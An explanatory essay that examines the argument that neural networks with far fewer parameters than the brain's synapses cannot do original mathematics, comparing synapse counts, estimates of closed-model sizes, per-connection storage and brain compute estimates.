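# Can neural networks with far fewer parameters than the human brain produce new theorems?

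## The claim that networks smaller than the brain cannot do original mathematics

An artificial neural network is a large calculation whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Outside estimates put the largest language models, the networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, at between one trillion and ten trillion parameters. The human brain has a hundred trillion or more synapses, the connections between nerve cells, whose strength can change with experience. Some people conclude from this gap that language models can reproduce skills they picked up from human work but are too small to do original mathematics. Most of the terms in this size argument need to be defined precisely before anyone can test it.

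### A network with nine parameters

Parameters are easiest to understand in a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two artificial neurons can do most of the work. Each multiplies both inputs by weights of its own, adds a further number (its bias), and passes on the result, or 0 if the result is negative. A third neuron, the output, then treats those two results in the same way. With x₁ and x₂ as the inputs, these settings work:

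- first neuron: h₁ = max(0, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)
- second neuron: h₂ = max(0, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)
- output: max(0, 1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0)

If both inputs are 1, the first neuron gives 2, the second gives 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. If only one input is 1, these two neurons give 1 and 0, and the output is 1. Each of the three neurons has two weights and a bias, so the network has nine parameters.

Training sets those nine numbers automatically, starting from random values. A program runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce it, and makes those small changes to all nine. It repeats this many times. Networks this small often get stuck on a bad setting, which happens less with larger ones. Inference is the use of the trained network with its parameters fixed.

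The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. A single run of the little network takes six multiplications and six additions, ignoring the check for negative values. That makes 12 FLOP, or two per weight. A training step takes about three times as many operations as a plain run, since the program must also trace the error back to each parameter. Training compute is the total number of operations used to set the parameters, and inference compute is the number used to run the model afterwards. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second.

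A language model is the same kind of object, but much larger and with a more elaborate layout. *What is an LLM?* (emptysqua.re, 2026), a computer scientist's talk for a general audience, describes such models as "just doing arithmetic, on a very large scale". The software converts words or pieces of words, called tokens, into lists of numbers, and the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At roughly two operations per parameter, a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token performs about two trillion operations to produce one. A proof a few thousand tokens long therefore takes a few thousand runs through the same fixed parameters. The number of parameters limits what a model can retain from training, but it does not determine how much calculation the model does on a problem, because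 the model can do more by writing more tokens.

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token in text that people wrote. A later stage uses problems with checkable answers. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, a verifier (a program or procedure that checks answers) picks out the good ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The method only works if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution. Much of the talk of "learned skills" comes from this stage. Such a process could easily make a model reliable at familiar kinds of problem, but it is less clear how it would lead to anything new.

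The comparison with the brain is based on the weights, which set how strongly one artificial neuron affects the next. The strength of a synapse plays a similar role between nerve cells. The likeness doesn't go much further. In Quanta Magazine (2025), the researcher Leo Kozachkov called artificial networks "huge simplifications" of biological ones. In the same article, the historian of science Matthew Cobb said that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's model of the nervous system, from which artificial networks descend, is "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems.

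### What counts as a new theorem

A theorem is a statement with a proof, and producing a new one is easy. If you multiply two fifty-digit primes that no one has ever multiplied together, the statement that the product has exactly those two prime factors is true, provable and new, but of no interest to anyone. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) makes the same point about research in general, that a simple chain of well-known facts will yield a correct new result, but finding one that is interesting and important is hard.

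A theorem does more if it answers a question that somebody had posed and nobody had settled. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five smaller fifth powers. The question stayed open until 1966, when Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin searched by computer and found

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides of the equation equal 61,917,364,224. This line of arithmetic is a complete proof of a theorem, namely that Euler's conjecture is false. Any verified counterexample also proves a theorem, because disproving a conjecture means proving its negation.

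Mathematicians value some theorems for what they explain or make possible. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, answered a question more than 350 years old. Number theorists value it at least as much for its method, which connected elliptic curves and modular forms, two kinds of object that had seemed unrelated. Other mathematicians later extended that method.

These three grades (merely new, an answer to a posed open question, valued by mathematicians) overlap somewhat, and people disagree about how to grade particular results. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points, lines and shapes. By the definitions above, the disproof is a theorem that answers an open question. In the discussion thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*,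 one commenter stressed that, according to some of the mathematicians involved in the coverage, the disproof had not required any grand new theory. People who reserve "original" for new theories will grade the result lower than people who care whether the conjecture was central.

A verifier cannot settle that kind of disagreement. As RAND notes, mathematicians can with effort state a theorem precisely enough for a computer to check the whole proof, which makes mathematics an unusually clear test of machine discovery. But the computer checks only correctness, and whether a research community finds a theorem interesting depends partly on taste and on which topics are fashionable.

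Many arguments about AI and originality arise because people use "novel" in stronger and weaker senses. In a Hacker News thread, one participant asked for problems that language models had solved after thousands of people had failed at them for decades. Another objected that this redefined the word, since a newly proved theorem is novel even if hardly anyone had worked on it. Both usages are defensible. The claim that networks smaller than the brain cannot do original mathematics must concern these two senses, because a pocket calculator can produce truths that are merely new.

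### The argument and its three strengths

Written out in full, the size argument has four premises:

1. The human brain does original mathematics, and it has at least 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) synapses.
2. Existing neural networks have far fewer parameters than that.
3. A parameter does no more than a synapse does.
4. Original research needs a capacity close to the brain's, while learned skills need less.

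It would follow that existing networks can have the skills but cannot do the research.

The argument has no canonical paper. It appears mostly in essays and forum debates, usually as a passing comparison and often in a discussion of something else. Patel, for instance, considers whether models need so much more data than people because they have fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, and rejects that explanation. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, rejects a related view, that the brain is a gigantic language model with a hundred trillion parameters. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he called this view coherent and said it was popular among people who work on language models because it suits the belief that AI needs only more scale. He objected that brains keep learning throughout life, learn by planning with a model of the world, and do not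 learn by pure imitation as language models do. He added that the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models.

The first premise is safe, but it shows only that a hundred trillion synapses are enough for mathematics, not that mathematics needs them all, since a brain also has to see, keep its balance and run a body. The second premise is true now but could become false with the next generation of models. The third is plausible for single connections. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* points out that a synapse, together with the branching cells it joins, is much more complicated than one number in a model. But the premise doesn't account for how often each connection operates, and computer chips run far faster than nerve cells.

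The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. People usually support it by observing that language models passed hard examinations well before they produced any notable mathematics. Lack of capacity would explain that, but so would several other things. Language Log quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who estimated in the days of GPT-4 that language models might have reached about the size of a cat's brain. He asked why they were still not as smart as a cat, and answered that something "conceptually big" was missing. LeCun started from the same kind of count as the size argument but drew the opposite conclusion, that if the design is wrong, the shortage of parameters is not the main problem. Language models have become much more capable since he said this, but it remains true that a small network's weakness may have causes other than its size.

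"Capacity" is also ambiguous. If it means the amount of knowledge a system can store, the fourth premise wrongly implies that language models should do badly. The essayist Gwern observes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a poor language model of 2024 had far broader knowledge than any single person. Defenders of the premise must therefore mean some other capacity, perhaps the ability to form a new concept and work with it for weeks, and explain why that ability should depend on the number of connections. Comparisons among people give them limited support, because Gwern accepts that brain volume has a causal relationship with intelligence but finds the effect surprisingly small.

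The strongest version of the claim is that no network with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses can ever do original mathematics. One clear example from any such network, at any date, would refute it. People could still dispute a particular example, either over the quality of the theorem or over how much of the work the network did, as opposed to the software and people around it.

A more cautious version is that current networks cannot do original mathematics unaided. Because this claim is about current networks, it could have been true in 2023 and false in 2026. "Unaided" is also ambiguous, because somebody usually chooses the problem, a person or program checks the proof, and somebody else may rewrite it. In June 2025 RAND expected researchers to pass ideas back and forth with models so often that it would be hard to tell afterwards how much credit a model deserved. Human mathematicians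 have colleagues, libraries and software too, so it seems unreasonable to demand that a model have no help. It is fairer to ask who supplied the idea that made the proof work.

The mildest version of the claim is that small size explains part of the networks' present weakness. No single theorem from a small network can refute this, because larger networks might still discover more. Testing it would require comparing models that differ in size and little else. A commenter in *scaling hypothesis 2*, a LessWrong thread about Gwern's essay, takes roughly this position on learning. The commenter has little doubt that the brain has more parameters and compute than language models, but attributes most of the human advantage in learning from little data to compact biases that evolution has built into the brain.

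A finding that larger models do better mathematics would support the claim that size partly explains mathematical ability. It would not show whether a smaller model can find a new theorem. People can easily argue for the weaker claim and then talk as if they had established that networks smaller than the brain cannot do original mathematics.

### Two meanings of "under-parameterised"

People who write about network size often call a model under-parameterised. Sometimes they mean that it has too few parameters compared with the brain, which just restates the second premise. In machine learning, the term more often means that a model has too few parameters for the amount of data it has to learn from. A model with more parameters than the data call for is over-parameterised.

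A network can be large for its data and still be tiny compared with the brain. The nine-parameter network has only four possible pairs of inputs, so it has more than two parameters for every possible example. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was also large for its data. It had 175 billion parameters, less than a five-hundredth of the brain's synapse count, and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Two years later, researchers adopted a rule of thumb of about twenty tokens per parameter, and by that standard GPT-3 had far too many parameters for that much text.

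Even a single essay can mix different standards for how many parameters are enough. Gwern calls GPT-3 "highly overparameterized" because engineers can shrink such a model by orders of magnitude, and elsewhere describes today's networks in general as "highly under-parameterized". The second remark is about how smoothly a network can separate one kind of example from another. With too few parameters, the boundaries are crude, and a tiny change to a picture can change the network's answer. Gwern cites rough estimates that networks that classify photographs are at least a hundred times too small to avoid this. That may well be a serious defect, but the shortage is relative to the data. It would take a separate argument to show that a network needs as many parameters as the brain has synapses before it can prove something new.

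## Counting parameters against synapses

The second premise of the size argument, that existing networks have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, is very probably true, but both numbers are estimates. Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain, and the companies that make the most capable language models keep their parameter counts secret. For one well-known model, the brain could have ten times as many synapses as the model has parameters, or several hundred times as many. It is also unclear how many parameters one synapse is equivalent to.

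### Neurons and synapses

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study in which researchers broke brain tissue down into a uniform mixture of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons, and counted samples. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that the study used only four brains, all from men, with counts between about 79 and 95 billion. With so few brains, the average for men could lie between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but that may not explain the lower average, since the second-lightest of the five had the most neurons. Roberto Lent, who led the group that studied the women, still supports the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025).

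Most of these neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that people rely on for language and reasoning, has about 16 billion, or 19% of the total, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The cortical count is uncertain, because three studies found averages of about 10, 16 and 21 billion, and within each study some people had twice as many neurons as others.

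Researchers usually estimate the number of synapses in the brain by multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. Common averages run from 1,000 to 10,000, which gives a total between 8.6 × 10¹³ and 8.6 × 10¹⁴, close to the usual estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product, because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. A bigger problem is that an average taken from the cortex doesn't apply to most neurons in the cerebellum, which are tiny granule cells that receive only four or five inputs each.

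Measurements of density avoid this problem. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre. The human cortex has a volume of roughly half a litre, or 500,000 cubic millimetres, so it would have about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses. That is within the usual range, and it means the cortex probably has most of the brain's synapses despite having only a fifth of its neurons. The dispute over whether the brain has 67 or 86 billion neurons matters little here, because the uncertainty about synapses is much larger.

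### Estimating the size of a secret model

The sizes of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are public. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion. For GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* lists the parameter count as undisclosed. Outsiders can try to estimate a closed model's size from its price and speed, but those also depend on the hardware and the company's profit margin.

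Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer a model's size from its knowledge instead. A model that knows what year an obscure museum opened must have stored the year during training, because it can't work it out. Each parameter can store only a few bits (a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely). A model that knows more obscure facts must therefore have more parameters, or at least more than some minimum.

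Li compiled 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Some were about capitals and other things that almost every model knows, and others were about computer scientists whose papers have only a few dozen citations. He put the questions to 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion, and fitted a line:

score = a × log₁₀(number of parameters) + b

The slope a was about 0.16, so a model with ten times as many parameters typically scored 16 percentage points higher. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measured its score and found the parameter count that matched it on the line. In the revised version of the study, GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters.

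On this line, five extra points double the estimated size, so the many quirks that shift a model's score by a few points matter a lot. A model from Nvidia with 70 billion parameters scored as if it had 490 billion. Claude Opus 4.8 came out at 236 billion, about a quarter of the estimate for the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic's later models decline to answer more often, and a refusal earns no points, so Li doesn't conclude that Anthropic shrank its models. Above a trillion parameters, the line is based on just two models of known size, so the estimates for the largest closed models are mostly extrapolation.

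The scoring rule affects the estimates even more. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a number that circulated widely. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could average below zero on the hard questions. Li's software rounded negative averages up to zero, although he had written that it didn't. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and brought them closer to those of large models. Each extra point then corresponded to a bigger increase in size, so the estimates for the best models rose sharply.

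In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, two researchers repeated the analysis without the rounding and without 131 questions they judged ambiguous or wrong, many of them about scientists who share a name with another scientist. They estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They didn't believe that figure either, and took the sixfold drop as evidence that the method can't yet give reliable numbers. Their line fits the models of known size less well than Li's did, and one commenter asked why anyone should prefer it, given that all such scoring rules are arbitrary.

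Li mostly agreed. In his reply, he tried other reasonable combinations of scoring rule and comparison group and got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. With questions from a single database, his original rule gave 163 trillion for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than the low estimate for the number of synapses in a human brain. Gemini had an unfair advantage because Li had used its answers to sort the questions by difficulty. Still, the method's estimates vary too much to establish how many fewer parameters a model has than the brain has synapses.

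The number of synapses per parameter depends on which estimates are used:

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Parameters | Ratio if the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses | Ratio if it has 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 trillion | 10 | 100 |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 21 | 210 |
| *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 1.5 trillion | 67 | 670 |

These ratios use central estimates. At the extremes of the error ranges, they would run from about 3 to nearly 4,000. The ratio for DeepSeek V4 Pro is between about 60 and 600. Its size is public, so all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the brain's synapse count.

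One could also count only some of a model's parameters. Most of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters and use only a few of them for each token. The parameters in use are the active parameters, and in the models that Li tested they typically numbered between 10 and 40 billion. But Li found that the total predicts a model's factual knowledge better than the active count does, so the total is the fairer match for synapses when the subject is storage. (The advantage looks smaller on other measures of fit, as the two researchers who checked his work noted.)

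A more solid finding from Li's study is that, among open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026, newer models held no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. This result held up in every reanalysis in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Over the same years, models of a given size became much better at tests of reasoning and programming. Parameter count is therefore a fairly good guide to how many facts a model can hold, but a much weaker guide to how well it reasons.

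### How much a connection can store

Even with exact totals, the ratio of synapses to parameters would only be meaningful if one synapse did about as much as one parameter. Storage is the easiest function to compare, because researchers have measured it in bits for both.

The best-known measurement for synapses comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), which used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. In a few places, one nerve fibre had made two separate synapses on the same branch of the same receiving neuron. The two synapses in each pair had carried the same signals, so experience should have given them the same strength. Any difference in strength would show how imprecisely the brain sets it.

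The two synapses in each pair were almost the same size. Across 17 pairs, including some from two other animals, sizes within a pair typically varied by only about 8%. A synapse's size is a good guide to its strength. The largest synapses in the block were 60 times the size of the smallest, a range that fits about 26 reliably distinguishable sizes, each roughly 17% larger than the one before. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

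The estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from only 17 pairs of synapses in one region of the rat brain. A single signal doesn't carry that much information about a synapse's strength, because synapses often fail to pass signals on. The researchers calculated that a synapse that responds to a tenth of its signals would need about 1,300 of them to average out the noise, which takes more than 20 minutes at one signal per second.

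Multiplying the number of synapses by 4.7 bits can also exaggerate how much a brain stores. Bartol and colleagues present 26 strengths as a minimum, because finer measurements could reveal more. But as *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* explains, the number of distinguishable states sets a ceiling on what a synapse can store, and a brain can only use the information that its neurons can read back. A researcher with a microscope can measure the size of a single synapse, but a neuron receives only the combined effect of thousands. The losses could be severe. In a mathematical model of synapses with just two possible strengths, *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* found that storage eventually grows only with the square root of the number of synapses, so a hundred times as many synapses would store only ten times as much. Real synapses are more complicated, so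 this formula shouldn't be applied to a whole brain.

The brain can also store information by growing new synapses and removing old ones. If a new synapse could form at any of 1,000 places, its location can store up to about 10 bits, twice as much as Bartol and colleagues found in a synapse's strength. A language model can't store information this way because its wiring is fixed before training, and training changes only the parameters.

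Experimenters can train an artificial network on material with a known information content and test how much it retains. Li cites two such results. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented facts and found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. John Morris and colleagues used a different method in 2025 and found about 3.6 bits. Both figures are well below the 8 or 16 bits of computer memory that a parameter typically takes up.

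A synapse can hold 4.7 bits and a parameter 3.6, a ratio of about 1.3, which barely changes the comparison. The brain would have room for 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ bits and GPT-5.5 for 5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³, so the brain would still hold between 13 and 870 times as much. The third premise of the size argument (that a parameter does no more than a synapse) therefore looks roughly right for storage.

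In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on reading and picture memory to estimate how quickly people take in information that they can later recall. Allowing for forgetting, he arrived at about 10⁹ bits over a lifetime. This is 125 megabytes, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses if the brain has 10¹⁴ of them. His estimate leaves out much else that a brain has to learn, such as how to recognise a face from the side or ride a bicycle. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, people would be using a very small part of their synapses' nominal capacity for things they can recall.

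### A deep network for a single neuron

Some people think that comparing one synapse with one parameter underestimates the brain, because they regard each neuron as a small computer. Language Log similarly objects that a synapse, together with the cells it connects, is far more complicated than a parameter. The most striking evidence for this view is *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London.

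The researchers started with a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from the cortex, including its branches and the chemistry of its synapses. They fed it random patterns of input and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial networks to predict its firing to the millisecond from the same input. A simple network failed, and the task required one with five to eight layers of artificial neurons, so the standard artificial neuron is a very poor model of a real one.

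Beniaguev and his colleagues measured how hard it is to imitate a neuron with parts that work differently. Their result doesn't show that a brain with 86 billion neurons is equivalent to 86 billion deep networks, which would make even the largest language model tiny by comparison. Something can be hard to imitate without being powerful. A pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers exactly, and a network of real neurons would need a great many cells to do the same, but that doesn't make the calculator's chip more powerful than all those cells.

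Most of the neuron's complexity also isn't adjustable. Much of the imitating network describes physics that every neuron of that type shares, like how electrical signals spread along a branch. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate the neuron. Parameters should be compared with the parts of a neuron that experience can change, which are mainly its synapses and perhaps some properties of its branches. The study doesn't establish how many of these there are, but it does show that a neuron can do more computation with its inputs than the multiply-and-add of an artificial neuron. It's an open question whether the brain needs this extra computation for mathematics or could get the same effect from a few more simple neurons.

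### How much of the brain does mathematics

Much of the brain is used for other things, so it would be fairer to compare a language model with only the parts a mathematician needs for mathematics, if those parts could be identified.

In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (2016), Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics from other fields while they judged whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. When the mathematicians thought about advanced mathematics, regions towards the top, front and lower sides of the brain became more active. These regions also respond to simple numbers and arithmetic, and they barely overlap with the regions that handle language.

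This suggests that mathematics relies on particular parts of the cortex. If those parts held a tenth of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses (a fraction chosen only for illustration), a mathematician would be using 10¹³, about the highest estimate of GPT-5.5's parameter count. But a scan shows only where activity differs between two tasks, so it misses any region that is equally active in both, even if mathematics would be impossible without it. The volunteers also had only a few seconds for each statement, while a mathematician may work on a proof for a year.

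People who have lost large parts of their brains give a more direct test. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy. Many of these children remain disabled, often because of the disease that made the operation necessary, but some grow up with ordinary language and reasoning. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six such adults and found that the networks in the remaining half were organised much like those in a complete brain. A few people are born without a cerebellum, which normally contains most of the brain's neurons. In 2015 doctors in China described one of them, a 24-year-old woman who walked unsteadily and had a mild intellectual disability.

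The most relevant case, though also the least reliable, is a student whom the British paediatrician John Lorber described around 1980. The student had a first-class degree in mathematics and a skull mostly full of fluid, with only a thin layer of cortex around it. Lorber's scans couldn't show how many neurons the student had, and slow pressure from fluid can squash tissue without destroying all of it. Earning a degree is also different from doing original research. The case may show only that a badly compressed brain can learn university mathematics.

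At most, the surgical cases show that people can reason well with half the usual cortex. This means ordinary human intelligence doesn't need every synapse, but half of 10¹⁴ synapses is still 5 × 10¹³, far more than the number of parameters in a language model.

Other species show that a raw neuron count can be a poor measure of intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human figure, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. Supporters of brain size as an explanation for intelligence can reply that intelligence depends on the cortex. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives humans 12 to 16 billion neurons there, compared with 6 to 11 billion for whales and elephants. But in 2014 Heidi Mortensen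 and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a human.

If that estimate is right, an animal can have more cortical neurons than a person and still do no mathematics. This is consistent with the size argument, in which a certain size is necessary for originality but not sufficient. But it makes the number of connections hard to use as a measure of ability across very different systems. Yann LeCun's comparison with cats, which Language Log reported, has the same problem. He multiplied a cat's 800 million neurons by 2,000 synapses each to get 1.6 trillion, about the same as a common estimate of GPT-4's parameter count. With about as many connections as a cat, GPT-4 could pass university exams but couldn't catch a mouse.

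### More facts in fewer connections

A language model with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain can recall far more facts than any person, which is puzzling if a parameter stores no more than a synapse does. At 2 bits per parameter, even the low estimate of GPT-5.5's parameter count implies that it could store about 3 × 10¹² bits, some 3,000 times what Landauer thought a person remembers. Nobody knows how much of that capacity GPT-5.5 uses, but no human expert could match its answers to Li's questions about minor researchers and provincial museums.

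Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, suggested in 2023 that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us", as quoted in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Backpropagation traces errors back to every parameter. Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain can do this, since a synapse seems to have access only to nearby signals. Gwern adds in the same essay that researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, but that all of them have performed worse than backpropagation or at best about as well.

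If Hinton is right, the size argument is weaker, because a network that makes better use of each connection needs fewer of them. But his evidence concerns how much a model knows, and a model has also read far more than a person. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on more than 10 trillion tokens, according to its *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eighty years, without stopping to sleep, would read about 10 billion words. Repetition also matters. Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database. Few people will ever see the founding date of a provincial museum even once. Their brains might have plenty of room for such facts, even though they never encounter them.

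This explanation is less flattering to language models than Hinton's, and it seems enough to explain why they know more trivia. It doesn't explain why the brain has so many synapses. Some must serve sight and movement, and others may provide reliability, since synapses are noisy and the brain may need several to do the work of one dependable parameter. Either reason would lower the number of parameters a model needs to match a mathematician's useful capacity.

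Gwern doubts that GPT-3 does as little as a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does, because it would be hard to say what the other 99,999 parts were, each needing a whole GPT-3. He finds a thousandth more plausible, though that would make brains look very wasteful with their connections. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he suggests that the waste has a purpose. A very large network that learns quickly from a small amount of varied experience might memorise little but find general rules that carry over to new situations. This would explain why people are forgetful but good at dealing with the unfamiliar. A language model, with fewer parameters and far more data, would know a great deal but generalise less well.

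This is the best argument for size that the comparison with the brain offers, because it explains why extra connections might help with original work even when they don't store extra facts. The proposal is speculative, and Gwern himself labels it "unlikely". He suggests testing it by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with unusually large changes to the parameters at each step, and then checking whether they do better on arithmetic and on images designed to fool them. A positive result would show that spare parameters can improve generalisation, but not that a network needs 10¹⁴ parameters to find a new proof. The test would itself use models well below that size.

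## Counting operations instead of connections

The number of connections in a brain or a model is a poor guide to how much calculation it does, because a connection used a hundred times a second contributes far more than one used once a second. The third premise of the size argument, that a parameter does no more than a synapse, looked roughly right for storage but fails for calculation, because a running model uses each active parameter much more often than a brain uses each synapse.

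The usual unit for comparing calculation is FLOP/s. Nerve cells don't do arithmetic on pairs of numbers, so nobody can count a brain's FLOP/s the way one might count its synapses. It makes more sense to ask how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, looked for speeds that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right software. One of his example tasks is to solve a set of new problems from the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, perfectly within six hours.

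Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, did this work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts but did not seek a representative sample, so he warned that they may have leaned towards low estimates. He used four methods and gave the most weight to one based on the biology of nerve cells.

### The cost of a spike

A neuron sends spikes, brief electrical pulses that run along a fibre to its synapses. At each synapse, the spike slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron, which fires its own spike if its voltage gets high enough. Cells contain much other machinery, but Carlsmith argues that it can affect what the brain achieves only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a program that reproduced those signals could leave out the rest. He calls this approach the mechanistic method.

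Carlsmith multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. He uses a low firing rate because spikes use a lot of energy. He relies mainly on a 2003 study in which Peter Lennie estimated from the brain's energy supply that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average. At 1.8 spikes a second they would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and at 13 they would need more than the whole body. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts made this kind of estimate popular, used a rate of 200. Researchers who record from living brains often find higher rates than Lennie's, possibly because their methods tend to pick out the most active cells.

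The simplest way to imitate a spike at a synapse takes one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron. There is nothing to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations. That covers a published estimate of 40 for the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for things he may have missed. The two ends of his range are therefore:

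- low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- high: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The program must also work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, even when few spikes arrive. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), his summary of the same work. The top of that range is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 that describes the currents through a neuron's membrane. With 10¹¹ neurons, this adds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This at most doubles the total, a small change when the top of the range is ten thousand times the bottom.

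Learning also takes computation, since experience changes the synapses. Carlsmith is unsure how much, but he thinks the same range plausibly covers it, partly because many of these changes happen more slowly than spikes. Brains also signal through chemicals that spread between cells, through electric fields, and perhaps through non-neuronal cells called glia. He accepts that these may matter but expects them to add little to the total, because each is slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary signalling, or has a less certain role.

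The most serious objection concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, because a branch can combine its own inputs before it passes anything on. Carlsmith illustrates how much computation this adds with a neuron that sums 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP each, and then applies a 10-FLOP function to the result, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches instead each sum 100 inputs and apply such a function, and the cell body combines the ten results in the same way, the total is 1,120 FLOP. That is only 11% more, although the branched neuron can do more interesting things. Each input enters only one branch, so even a neuron with as many branches as inputs would need only about 11 times as many FLOP as the simple one.

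This calculation assumes that both neurons update equally often. If a program recomputes every branch each millisecond instead of waiting for spikes, a few hundred branches per neuron could make the simulation require hundreds of times more computation. Some simulations also update every synapse each millisecond. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, regardless of how many operations each update takes. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep network to imitate a single neuron. Running one copy for every neuron in the brain would require about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats that result as a sign that neurons may be more complicated than simple models allow, but he gives it little weight because a smaller network might imitate the neuron equally well.

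Other considerations favor a lower estimate. Neurons are noisy, and many seem to duplicate one another's work, so a program might not need to model them individually. The mechanistic method would also overestimate how many operations it takes to do the work of machines that people have built. For example, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more operations than doing the same arithmetic directly. Carlsmith finds these reasons more convincing than the reasons for a higher estimate.

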